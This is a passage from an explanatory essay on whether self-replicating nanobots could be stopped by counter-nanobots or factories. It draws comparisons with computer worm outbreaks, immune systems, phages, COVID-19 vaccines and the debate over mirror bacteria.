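Marlow tried to limit these dangers by giving his superswarm no central command. If part of it became defective or fell under hostile control, the rest would attack that part. This might contain a local failure, but not a flaw that every machine shared. Marlow admitted that if the swarm went wrong on a large scale, "there will be no stopping it". He called the plan insane, but thought that having no superswarm was probably more insane.

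Marlow was also certain that the superswarm would defeat any attacker, because it would outnumber the replicators and surround them from the start. A swarm dense enough to do that everywhere could meet the search condition without copying itself. Copying would matter for a sparse swarm, but it would lack the overwhelming numbers that made him confident.

The immune system that Kurzweil described in 2006 would also copy itself, but the arithmetic does not show that defenders must do this. There need to be either enough defenders already in place or a way to quickly make more, and other machines could make them.

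Freitas and Vassar thought that a constant concentration of counter-nanobots would be enough, so there was no need to risk letting them copy themselves. Freitas also called for an international moratorium on building "autonomous foraging replicators", which would include any counter-nanobot that fed and copied itself in the wild. Programmers have faced the same choice on a smaller scale when deciding whether to release computer worms written to remove other worms.

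One compromise is to let the machines copy themselves only when people allow it. Freitas mentioned the "broadcast architecture", in which each machine lacks a full set of instructions and has to receive them from outside. Freitas and Merkle also suggested limits on what self-copying machines can feed on, how far they can move and whether their instructions can change. These limits would make runaway copying less likely, but they would also weaken the defence somewhat. An attacker could try to jam the broadcast, and machines that needed a special food could multiply only where somebody delivered it.

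### Factories that multiply in advance

A safer way to use exponential growth is to confine it to factories, which would build more factories before an attack and then make counter-nanobots that could not copy themselves. Drexler had something like this in mind when he wrote, in a passage that Marlow reprints, that active shields could have "overwhelming strength through abundant, replicator-built hardware". Like the desktop factories that Drexler and Phoenix proposed, these factories would not need to gather materials from their surroundings, so a faulty one would stop when its supplies ran out.

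Drexler estimated that a molecular manufacturing system could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. At that rate, 24,000 tonnes of factories could produce 88,000 tonnes of counter-nanobots in an hour. One kilogram of factory could in theory grow to 24,000 tonnes in less than five hours. Supplying the materials and power would probably take far longer, but a delay of months would not matter if the factories were finished before the attack. The waste heat from building them would also have escaped into space by then.

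Factories may even be able to make machines that could not reproduce themselves. Freitas suspected that diamond-building might be reliable only in the cold. In a study proposal for the Lifeboat Foundation, he wrote that medical nanorobots from a refrigerated factory would still work at room temperature as long as they did no atom-by-atom building themselves. If his suspicion is correct, neither diamond-building replicators nor self-copying counter-nanobots could reliably reproduce at room temperature, but factory-made counter-nanobots could still work.

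### Could factories outproduce replicators?

In the same 1999 discussion, Billy Brown argued that factories would outproduce the replicators. He reasoned that replicators could not grow much faster than ordinary microbes because they could get energy only from organic matter and sunlight. The defenders could run their factories on the electrical grid and multiply far more quickly. They would also have a rear area for gathering reserves and building new machines, while the replicators would be disorganised. In another message, he added that military nanobots should be easier to make because they would not have to survive in the wild.

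Eugene Leitl called Brown's conclusion a non sequitur and asked whether the grid ran on "magical fairy-dust." He wrote that a military replicator would be designed to multiply by converting organic matter, and that Brown had left out reconnaissance, planning, transport and deployment.

Brown was right that energy limits how fast a replicator can grow. If building a replicator takes 100 MJ per kilogram, one with a growth time of 100 seconds would need a million watts per kilogram, or about 2 × 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. That is twice the top of the range that Freitas gave for typical nanomachine designs and 2,000 times the top of his range for living things. Freitas put the recoverable energy in living matter at about 10 MJ per kilogram, so the replicator would have to burn ten times its own weight in living matter every 100 seconds. A growth time closer to that of bacteria would be much easier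 to sustain.

But the grid supplies little energy compared with what the biosphere stores. Freitas estimates that people generated about 10¹³ watts of power of all kinds in 2000. If factories used all of it, they could make 100 tonnes of counter-nanobots a second. Replicators with a growth time of 100 seconds would add mass faster than that once they weighed 10,000 tonnes in total. A single minimal replicator would reach that point in about 95 minutes, or about 29 hours if it and its copies grew only as fast as bacteria. At 10¹³ watts, people would need more than 300 years to generate the 10²³ joules that the biosphere stores.

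Brown's conclusion therefore holds only early in an attack, and only if the factories already exist. The defenders do not have to match the replicators' output, though. If one counter-nanobot can hold 100 replicators of the same weight, the 360,000 tonnes produced in an hour at full power could hold 36 million tonnes of replicators. Factories could also stockpile counter-nanobots over a much longer period. Even the 2.6 billion tonnes needed to protect all living matter from the fastest replicators would take about ten months to produce at full power, or just over eight years at a tenth of it.

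Leitl's point about transport is harder to answer. A replicator builds its copies where it finds raw material, while a counter-nanobot made in a factory has to travel to the outbreak. Brown's rear area would help against a single spreading outbreak, but a million simultaneous releases might leave nowhere to put one.

Sandberg replied that the defenders had the advantage in planning. Unless the technology arrived in a sudden breakthrough, they would have time to prepare before they met any replicators, and evolving replicators would be poor at planning. He also doubted that a rational army would release a weapon that could evolve, since it might become able to penetrate the army's own defences. This is a good argument against relying on evolution, but it is less reassuring if an attacker does the planning and releases replicators that do not evolve.

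The exchange did not settle the matter. Leitl called people who dismissed the danger "really scary" and wanted a nanotechnology version of the emergency teams that respond to computer attacks. Brown (1999) answered that they seemed to be making different basic assumptions about how the technology would work. Those assumptions strongly affect how much time defenders would have. Factories would have about a day to make and deliver what the stockpile lacked if the replicators grew like bacteria, but almost everything would have to be in place before the release to stop Freitas's fastest machines.

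## What happened when computer worms met their countermeasures

Nobody has tested counter-nanobots against self-replicating nanobots, but people have released computer worms onto the internet, and researchers have measured how fast the worms multiplied and how quickly defenders responded. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network without anyone opening a file. Each infected machine scans for others with the same security flaw, so the number infected grows exponentially until few vulnerable machines are left.

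### Code Red and Slammer

On 18 June 2001, the security company eEye announced a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Eight days later, Microsoft released a patch to remove it. The first version of the Code Red worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. eEye's engineers analyzed it the next night. On 19 July a slightly altered version began to spread, and *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002) reports that it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

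The defenders had therefore finished most of their work before the fast outbreak began. They knew about the flaw, had seen the worm and had published a patch 23 days earlier. But owners still had to install it on their own machines. So many infected machines were probing the internet on 19 July that the worm got into many computers while their owners were applying the patch.

Moore and colleagues then measured how quickly people patched the infected machines. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they checked a random sample of 10,000 of these machines for the patch. During the last week of July, the number of patched machines rose by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would start spreading again on 1 August. It did, and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share climbed from 32 to 64 per cent only after that.

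Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, was far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a patch six months before. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but it grounded flights and put cash machines out of action by overloading networks.

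| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Time between patch and outbreak | 23 days | About six months |
| Doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Growth time, τ | 53 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Machines infected | More than 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Time taken | Less than 14 hours | About 10 minutes |

At its initial speed, Slammer could have spread from one machine to 75,000 in two minutes and 18 seconds. It took longer because its copies used up the capacity of the networks they spread through. Like waste heat in Freitas's scenario, this limit took effect late, after about three minutes.

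Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. Slammer was unusually easy to block because little other traffic looked like it. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest blocking began long after almost every vulnerable machine was infected. They concluded that defences against such worms had to be automatic. They also pointed out that a subtler worm might have stopped probing after ten minutes and stayed dormant on the machines it had infected. Defenders would then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

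### How fast and how complete a quarantine must be

Because patching was so slow, researchers asked whether the network itself could stop a worm. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm like Code Red in a population of 360,000 vulnerable machines and measured how many it infected in 24 hours. They thought specialists would need at least that long to develop and distribute a cure. A worm that happens to find a few victims early stays ahead, so they ran each case at least 100 times and reported the infection level that 95 per cent of runs stayed below. With no defence, the average worm had infected 55 per cent of the machines after four hours, but one that spread quickly at first by chance could have infected 80 per cent.

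Researchers tested two kinds of defence, at first assuming that every machine took part in the defence. The first blocks all traffic from addresses known to be infected. To keep the worm below 1 per cent of machines, it had to block each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. The second, content filtering, blocks any message that contains the worm's code. It could begin up to two hours after the outbreak started and still meet the same limit, because identifying one copy of the worm was enough to block them all.

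The 20-minute limit is the simulated worm's growth time. An infected machine took about 20 minutes on average to infect another, so the defence worked if it cut machines off before they had replaced themselves. This is the same rule as the search condition for counter-nanobots, which must catch replicators faster than they copy. (The simulated worm doubled about every 14 minutes, while the real one took 37, so defenders might in practice have had more than twice as long.)

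Faster worms leave proportionally less time to respond. To keep infections to 10 per cent against a worm that probed ten times as fast as Code Red, content filtering had to start within 18 minutes and address blocking within three. At a hundred times Code Red's rate, even content filtering had to start within about two minutes. The worm ten times as fast as Code Red had a growth time of about two minutes, close to the 100 seconds of Freitas's minimal replicator.

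The researchers then considered cases where only some networks used filters. They used a map of the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001 and assumed the filters took two hours to react. With filters at the edges of three-quarters of customer networks, the worm infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. With filters at the 40 largest internet providers, it infected less than 5 per cent. A few large providers can do more than thousands of small networks because they carry other people's traffic. The ten largest were on 88 per cent of the routes between vulnerable machines.

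Even the 100 largest providers, however, could not guarantee keeping infections below 18 per cent against the worm that was ten times as fast, although the simulation let them react in under a second. They left open only 0.3 per cent of the routes between networks, or 1.1 per cent of those between individual machines, but the worm spread through these gaps, and beyond a certain point a quicker reaction could not make up for them.

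Replicators would be harder to confine in this respect, because forests and soils have no equivalent of the large internet providers. Where a planet-wide net like Freitas's did not reach, defenders would have to protect each place separately, as the customer networks did.

### Welchia, the worm that removed a worm

Useful worms predate the internet's first major outbreak. In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox wrote worms that did chores such as posting announcements. According to Moore and colleagues, researchers abandoned such worms after realising how serious a malfunction could be.

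Another counter-worm, Welchia, began spreading on 18 August 2003. It targeted Blaster, a worm that had infected more than 100,000 Windows computers within a week through a flaw Microsoft had patched nearly four weeks before the outbreak. Welchia entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. According to the trade blog Smarter MSP, it was due to delete itself at the start of 2004.

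Welchia, a defensive worm, reached the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet at 3:05 that afternoon. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) describes service as "crippled" for thousands of users. The network's contractor began installing an antivirus update within minutes of receiving it, but Welchia had already infected many of the machines.

Accounts of Welchia's damage to the Navy's network differ. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a Berkeley computer scientist, cited a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. IT World Canada reported that the Navy denied earlier statements that the network had been taken offline and said the attack had affected only the unclassified part. According to Smarter MSP, Blaster had never infected the Navy's network, so Welchia disrupted it without removing anything. Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada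 to check in passengers by hand.

Most of this harm came from the number of messages Welchia sent while looking for machines to repair. Internet News' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* reported that it could cripple a company's network even where every machine had the patch for Blaster's flaw, because, as Vincent Weafer of the antivirus company Symantec explained, Welchia had a second way in. Heat would limit two populations of nanobots as network capacity limited the two worms, and in both cases the defenders could exceed the shared limit by themselves.

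One case is too little evidence to rule out defensive worms, though Weaver called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for them. An anonymous programmer released Welchia within a week of Blaster, presumably with little testing, and a government could do better. But a self-copying defence designed after an attack has begun would be similarly rushed. Welchia is also the nearest real example of what Joy feared from an active shield, a defence that harms the system it protects.

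Welchia also failed to eliminate Blaster. eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* reports that Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of Blaster a day in 2005. Microsoft had more success with a better firewall, which filtered incoming connections and was switched on by default in a later version of Windows. The company saw "an immediate benefit" against this type of attack. The firewall was already running when the worm arrived, so it did not have to find Blaster or spread faster than it.

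### When a late counter-worm helps

Some researchers thought counter-worms still deserved study. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* considers defences that clean infected machines or patch vulnerable ones without their owners' knowledge. It acknowledges the legal and ethical problems of doing this on the open internet, and suggests a more immediate use on private networks owned by one company or government agency.

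In models that compare content filtering with counter-worms, filtering works better if enough of the network uses it. If too few networks use it, or if the filters can block only addresses, a counter-worm can do better because it can reach parts of the network that have no filters.

The effect of a late start depends on what the counter-worm can do to infected machines. Suppose a worm and a counter-worm each start from one machine, spread at Code Red's measured speed among 360,000 vulnerable machines, and do not overload the network. If the counter-worm can protect only uninfected machines, the worm keeps its early lead, and a counter-worm released two hours late would save about 10 per cent of the machines.

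If the counter-worm can also clean infected machines and spread from them, it eventually removes every copy of the worm. The table shows what happens before then, calculated with the same kind of epidemic equation as in the quarantine study.

| Delay before release of the counter-worm | Largest share infected at one time | Share infected at some point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 31% |
| 1 hour | 34% | 54% |
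| 2 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 6 hours | 93% | 99% |

A counter-worm that starts six hours late is still useful if the worm only wastes network capacity, because it still leaves every machine clean. If the worm erases data as soon as it arrives, a counter-worm that late saves almost no data. Replicators are like the second worm, because removing them does not restore the leaves they have already eaten.

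As with self-copying counter-nanobots, a larger starting number compensates for a later release. A counter-worm released two hours late from 1,000 machines would keep the share of machines ever infected below 1 per cent. One released eight hours late from 1,000 machines would do about as well as a single copy released two hours late. Defenders would need to arrange access to those 1,000 machines in advance.

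### Attack and repair times today

Attackers have become quicker since Code Red and Slammer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of seven days before its patch was released. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

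Other measurements are less extreme. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers had used about 23 per cent of known exploited flaws on or before the day of publication. The median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws fell from 120 days to 80. The companies count different incidents and include only exploited flaws, so the figures do not show how soon attackers would use a typical flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

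Repair is usually slower. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* describes a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws the US government lists as under attack, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Moody's puts the median for known exploited flaws at 87 days. A US government directive now recommends repairing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

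These delays weaken Kurzweil's argument from antivirus software. Some victims can also no longer count on recovering their data after an attack. Kutscher found that ransomware groups, which lock up data and demand payment, now destroy the backups too.

Detection can take months when an attacker values secrecy over speed. In Kutscher's figures for 2025, the median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median for espionage was 122 days. One spying program stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep records of network activity for only 90. This partly supports Yudkowsky's comparison with computer security, because defenders who can inspect every byte still overlook intruders for months.

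### What carries over to nanobots

Worms are most comparable to nanobots in how growth competes with the speed of the response, because the equations do not depend on what is being copied. Gaps in coverage also do similar damage in both cases, whether the gap is 1 per cent of the routes between machines or an unprotected part of a forest.

Slammer doubled about eight times as fast as Freitas's minimal replicator would, but it ran out of vulnerable computers after about 16 doublings, while a single replicator would need 109 doublings to convert the biosphere. Worms need no raw material and produce no significant extra heat, since the computers they infect are already built and running. A worm can also reach another continent over the network in less than a second, while a replicator carried by the wind would take days or weeks.

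Some of these differences suggest that defenders might do better against nanobots than they did against worms. Code Red and Slammer succeeded because hundreds of thousands of computer owners had not installed a free patch. A government that kept its own counter-nanobots would not need each landowner to act.

Other differences make computers easier to defend. A patch can be copied a million times at almost no cost and sent around the world in seconds, whereas a million tonnes of counter-nanobots have to be built and transported. A patched machine also stays immune to that worm, so each repair permanently leaves the worm fewer machines to infect. No comparable patch would make a leaf inedible to nanobots, so counter-nanobots would protect it only while enough of them stayed nearby.

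Counter-nanobots already in place could gain part of this advantage if people could update them by radio. Once one counter-nanobot had identified a new replicator, people could broadcast a description of it so that all the others could recognise it, much as content filters can block every copy of a worm after somebody has analysed one. But an attacker who could forge the broadcast could switch off the whole defence at once.

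## What immune systems, vaccines and mirror bacteria show

Microbes resemble nanobots more closely than computer worms do, because microbes build copies of themselves from matter they find and must travel to reach more of it. Immune systems have fought microbes for hundreds of millions of years, and Drexler and Freitas both drew on that success in arguing that a defence against nanobots could work.

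### How a body holds out for its specialists

The human body has general defences ready before a microbe arrives. Skin and mucus keep most microbes out, and white blood cells such as neutrophils and macrophages attack the rest within minutes or hours. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* explains that these cells recognise molecules that many microbes share, such as the sugars in their cell walls. They can therefore attack a microbe that the body has never encountered.

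Specific defences take days to build up because the body has very few of the white blood cells, called T cells and B cells, that fit any one microbe. Macrophages and similar cells display pieces of the microbes they have killed to T cells. The T cells that fit those pieces multiply and prompt matching B cells to make antibodies, which mark the microbe for destruction. The matching cells divide about two to four times a day, so the body usually needs around a week to make enough of them to turn back a first infection.

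*E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, can double every 20 minutes in a rich laboratory broth. If one bacterium kept up that rate inside a person, its descendants would weigh as much as the person in under 19 hours. Specialised immune cells can stop the microbe only because scarce food and the body's general defences slow it first.

Suppose these together stretch the doubling time to 12 hours, and 100 million microbes are enough to kill. A person infected with 1,000 microbes has 16 million after a week, when the specialists are ready. A person infected with 100,000 reaches 100 million after five days and dies before the specialists are ready. A large dose may also saturate the neutrophils, as it did in the mouse experiments, which would make the microbes double faster.

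Small doses of bacteria often enter the body. McCarty and Moorhouse cite a study in which bacteria entered the blood of 40 per cent of people after they flossed their teeth, and the immune system quickly cleared the bacteria. But a small dose is not always safe, because as few as ten cells of some harmful strains of *E. coli* can start an infection.

Counter-nanobots could divide the work in a similar way. A standing force too small to stop the replicators would still slow them. If it removed them half as fast as they copied, the population would take twice as long to grow, and the warning window would double. If it removed them at nine-tenths of the copying rate, the window would be ten times as long, provided the force could keep up that rate as the replicators multiplied. But this would take nine-tenths of the machines needed to stop the replicators altogether.

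The body's two sets of defences also depend on each other. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, describe inherited disorders that disable either the general defences' alarm signals or the step that shows pieces of microbes to T cells. Each disorder causes severe infections from early in life and kills at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere note that when defences work in parallel, one can partly make up for the failure of another, but when they work in series, one weak defence can disable them all. The stages of a nanobot defence are mostly in series, so if the sensors miss the replicators, the counter-nanobots are not released, however many are stored.

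### Why the comparison flatters a planetary defence

The 1997 exchange about active shields began with this comparison. In the message Bostrom was answering, Anders Sandberg wrote that immune systems do "a fairly good job against natural 'goo'" but use a lot of energy, and that animals evolved sex, despite its complications, to improve their chances against it. He concluded that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

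A defence that is good enough to preserve a species may not be good enough to protect a planet. In their NanoShield proposal, Freitas and Vassar warned that nature can lose individual hosts without losing the whole species. If a defence defeats 99.9 per cent of attacks and a million animals each face one attack, about 1,000 die and the rest survive. A single biosphere that faced 700 such attacks would have only about an even chance of surviving them all.

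Microbes and their hosts evolved together. A microbe that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection often favours milder strains. The myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common and the rabbits had begun to evolve resistance. A designed replicator would not face this pressure if it could consume its host and spread to another.

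Hosts have fared much worse against microbes they did not evolve with. McCarty and Moorhouse describe a fungus that global trade carried to amphibians with no natural immunity. It has driven at least 90 species extinct and caused the populations of hundreds more to collapse. All of those species had immune systems but did not have time to adapt.

### What phages do to bacteria

Phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, are the best-studied example of defenders that multiply by destroying their targets. A phage enters a bacterium, uses it to make more phages and usually bursts it.

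A standard model, leaving out the delay between infection and bursting, has B bacteria and P phages per millilitre:

dB/dt = rB − aBP and dP/dt = baBP − mP.

Here r is the bacteria's growth rate, a is the volume each phage effectively searches per minute, b is the number of new phages from each burst cell, and m is the phages' decay rate. The bacteria decline only when the phage density P is greater than r/a, which is the same search condition that applies to counter-nanobots. But the phages also need a minimum density of bacteria, because they increase only when B is greater than m/(ba).

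In round figures typical of laboratory phages, a is a billionth of a millilitre per minute, each burst releases 100 phages, and a phage lasts a day on average. Bacteria that double every 20 minutes then start to decline when phages reach 35 million per millilitre. Below about 7,000 bacteria per millilitre, new phages no longer replace those that decay, so the phages dwindle and the bacteria recover.

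Predators of this kind can therefore greatly reduce their prey without eliminating it. Cooper and Sweere write that a specialist predator cannot drive its prey extinct by itself in a well-mixed population, because its own numbers collapse first. It can cause local extinction if the population is small or patchy, or if the predator has something else to live on.

Counter-nanobots that built their copies only from wrecked replicators would face the same limit, though they could lower it by lasting longer. In the model, a phage that survived for a year instead of a day could maintain its numbers with only about 19 bacteria per millilitre. Counter-nanobots made in a factory would avoid the limit, since people could keep making them however rare the replicators became, and this supply could let them eliminate the last replicators.

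Variation among prey cells also protects them, even within a single strain. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes an experiment in which two species of phage lived on one strain of *E. coli*. One did better in fast-growing cells and the other in slow-growing ones, so neither displaced the other. A defence designed for fast-copying nanobots might similarly miss those that were short of food or had stopped copying.

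Bacteria can be resistant to a predator before they encounter it. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of *E. coli* and then exposed each to a phage. The number of resistant cells ranged from none to more than a hundred, because in some cultures a chance mutation had occurred early and many descendants had inherited it. If exposure had caused the resistance, the numbers should have been similar in every culture. McCarty and Moorhouse estimate that each letter of DNA has about a one in ten billion chance of changing at each cell division, so among trillions of bacteria, nearly every possible single-letter change will have happened somewhere.

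Phages evolve too. Researchers at Michigan State University found that one group of phages common in the human gut has mutation hotspots in the genes it uses to overcome bacterial defences. These phages' offspring therefore differ from one another, and some are likely to overcome whatever defence they meet.

Checks for altered instructions could prevent most of this evolution in nanobots, but an attacker could release a hundred different designs at once. Defenders could follow the example of the phages and stock several kinds of counter-nanobot, but each kind would need enough machines to meet the search condition by itself against the replicators that only it could catch.

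### Three days to design, two years to deliver

Vaccines are the clearest case of people designing a defence after the threat has appeared. The table gives the main dates for COVID-19.

| Step | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 10 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna finishes designing its vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 3 |
| Moderna makes its first batch | 7 February 2020 | 28 |
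| Doses are ready for the first trial | 24 February 2020 | 45 |
| The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 18 December 2020 | 343 |
| Half the world's people have had a dose of some vaccine | About November 2021 | About 660 |

Designing the vaccine took less than 1 per cent of the time to authorisation and less than half a per cent of the time to reach half the world. Design was quick partly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Most of the delay came from testing the vaccine, making billions of doses and distributing them. When half the world had received a dose, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. McCarty and Moorhouse note that most people had caught the virus at least once before most had been vaccinated.

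The vaccines still saved millions of lives, because the virus killed only a small proportion of the people it infected and because people had slowed it by staying apart. In some early outbreaks, cases doubled about every three days. At that rate, one case would have become eight billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days, if nothing had slowed the virus, not even a shortage of people left to infect.

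That is almost exactly the target that the G7 countries set in 2021. Their 100 Days Mission aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks the mission. According to its *Fifth Implementation Report*, which covers 2025, cuts to health and research budgets and the closure of major US programmes have disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines. The mission also still depends on a small number of funders.

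Even if the mission succeeded, 100 days would be too slow for most of the replicators considered so far. A single replicator with a growth time of one day would convert the biosphere in 76 days. A 100-day response could be in time only if the growth time were longer than about 32 hours, and that allows no time for delivery. Counter-nanobots might need less testing than a vaccine, since people facing the loss of the biosphere would accept more risk, but they would have to be delivered to every forest and field, not just to people.

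### Mirror bacteria

In 1997 Bostrom also asked whether complicated organisms would survive if attackers introduced new chemical reactions. Biologists have since begun to study a similar question about mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed mirror-image forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a cell in which every such molecule was reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life.

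In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, with a 300-page technical report. The paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argued that mirror bacteria could evade much of the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because those systems recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. Ordinary phages could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to digest them. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species. Most of its members had at first been sceptical of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror life.

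The danger comes more from slow removal than from fast growth. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to grow more slowly than ordinary ones, because they could not use much of the food around them. But their numbers could still rise if little killed them. McCarty and Moorhouse calculate that if a population starting from one mirror cell grew by 10 per cent a day, with no shortage of nutrients, it would exceed 10³¹ cells after two years, more than all the bacteria on Earth. This holds if the growth compounds continuously, with a growth time of ten days. Such growth is nearly 9,000 times as slow as that of Freitas's minimal replicator, and biologists still doubt that anyone could stop it.

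### Why the proposed countermeasures fall short

Adamala and colleagues considered mirror-image antibiotics, resistant crops and mirror phages, and judged them "very unlikely to be sufficient". Their main reason was that people could not deploy the countermeasures widely enough across the world's ecosystems while the bacteria spread and evolved, rather than that the countermeasures would fail to kill mirror bacteria. They thought countermeasures might give limited or local protection.

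Mirror phages would multiply wherever they found mirror bacteria, which would help with delivery. But they would die out locally before the last of their prey did, as phages usually do. Hanks, the editor of the news site The Debrief, quotes the technical report's conclusion that they could reduce the peak population of mirror bacteria but had "little realistic prospect of averting these large and irreversible harms". Because mirror phages could reproduce only in mirror bacteria, nobody could fully test them without first making the bacteria they were meant to control.

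Individual patients have better prospects. Cooper and Sweere expect some existing antibiotics to work, and think new drugs and vaccines are possible. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection, and if mirror bacteria evaded it, every patient would be like someone with a severe immune deficiency. According to McCarty and Moorhouse, the most promising type of vaccine normally takes five to ten years to develop. Cooper and Sweere call control in the wider environment "close to hopeless", because treatment could cover only small areas and would have to continue indefinitely to keep the bacteria from returning. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) similarly describes countermeasures for people as extremely difficult, and those for all affected species and the environment as probably impossible.

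These judgements concern today's biotechnology. A civilisation with factories for counter-nanobots could deliver far more countermeasures. If microbivores could catch mirror bacteria as easily as Freitas expected them to catch ordinary bacteria in blood, about 300,000 tonnes of microbivores, spread evenly through all living matter, could control a population with a growth time of ten days. Controlling mirror bacteria that doubled every 20 minutes would take about 150 million tonnes. Neither figure includes the microbivores needed in soil or seawater, where the bacteria could also live. Mirror bacteria are therefore strong evidence that a defence would fail if it started late and could deliver little, but weaker evidence that one with machines built in advance would fail.

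### Replies to the warning

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), the materials scientist Richard Robinson says nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be viable, competitive or stable outside carefully controlled conditions. Another respondent does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. Cooper and Sweere answer that researchers have studied mirror molecules for decades and can test how immune systems and enzymes respond to them without making a whole organism. This research supports the claim that many defences would miss mirror bacteria, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the bacteria would compete in real soil or seawater.

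Others object that the debate has neglected the benefits. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, suggest that mirror bacteria might store information for very long periods, though they want safeguards at least as strict as those for natural organisms. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, an account of symposia in Japan, describes hopes for new drugs and materials as well as talks on the risks. Adamala and colleagues reply that chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror organisms. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* makes the same distinction, rating the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

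According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, early enthusiasts expected mirror life to be safe because it would be cut off from the rest of biology. The technical report treats that isolation as the main danger, since it would also cut mirror life off from everything that keeps bacteria in check. Nanobot designers could make a similar mistake by assuming that a machine unlike any living thing would be harmless to living things.

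Adamala and colleagues did not trust a defence against mirror bacteria, so they recommended that nobody create them and that funders refuse to support attempts. Joy proposed the same course for the most dangerous nanotechnology, and Freitas expected it to fail. For mirror bacteria, it seems to be holding so far. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reported in July that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, and that experts thought it would take another 10 to 30 years. Restraint is easier while the work is this hard and offers so little profit. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that philanthropies concerned with existential risk have backed much of the recent campaign, and raises the question of whose views are missing from it.

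Researchers are already working on ways to detect mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes adding fluorescent probes to a sample and measuring which way the light they emit twists, which would reveal reversed molecules. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that the researchers have not yet run any experiments, but they could develop the method using ordinary cells. Mirror bacteria could not easily hide from this test, because the reversed molecules that protected them from immune systems would also reveal them. A nanobot disguised as a common bacterium might have no comparable feature to detect.

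## Whether the defence would be ready before the attack

The defenders need sensors, factories and stocks in place before anybody releases replicators, so the outcome also depends on a slower race, lasting years, between the people who could build a replicator and the people preparing the defence.

Bostrom's period of vulnerability starts when somebody can build a dangerous replicator and ends when a working defence is in place. If it lasts Y years and the chance of a release is a steady p per year, the chance of getting through it without a release is

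e^(−pY).

If the chance of a release were 2 per cent a year, the world would have a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years without one and a 67 per cent chance of getting through 20. Nobody knows the yearly chance of a release or how many years would separate the first replicator from a finished defence, but halving either would reduce the danger by about the same amount. People can shorten the gap by finishing the defence sooner or delaying the first replicator, and they can also make a release less likely.

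### Whether a replicator is easier to build than a shield

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly be wiped out, roughly in order of probability, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He thought a period of vulnerability was likely because a destructive nanobot would be "considerably easier to develop" than an active shield. Keeping the technology out of the wrong hands would be hard, because building a nanobot doesn't require rare isotopes or a large, easily identified factory.

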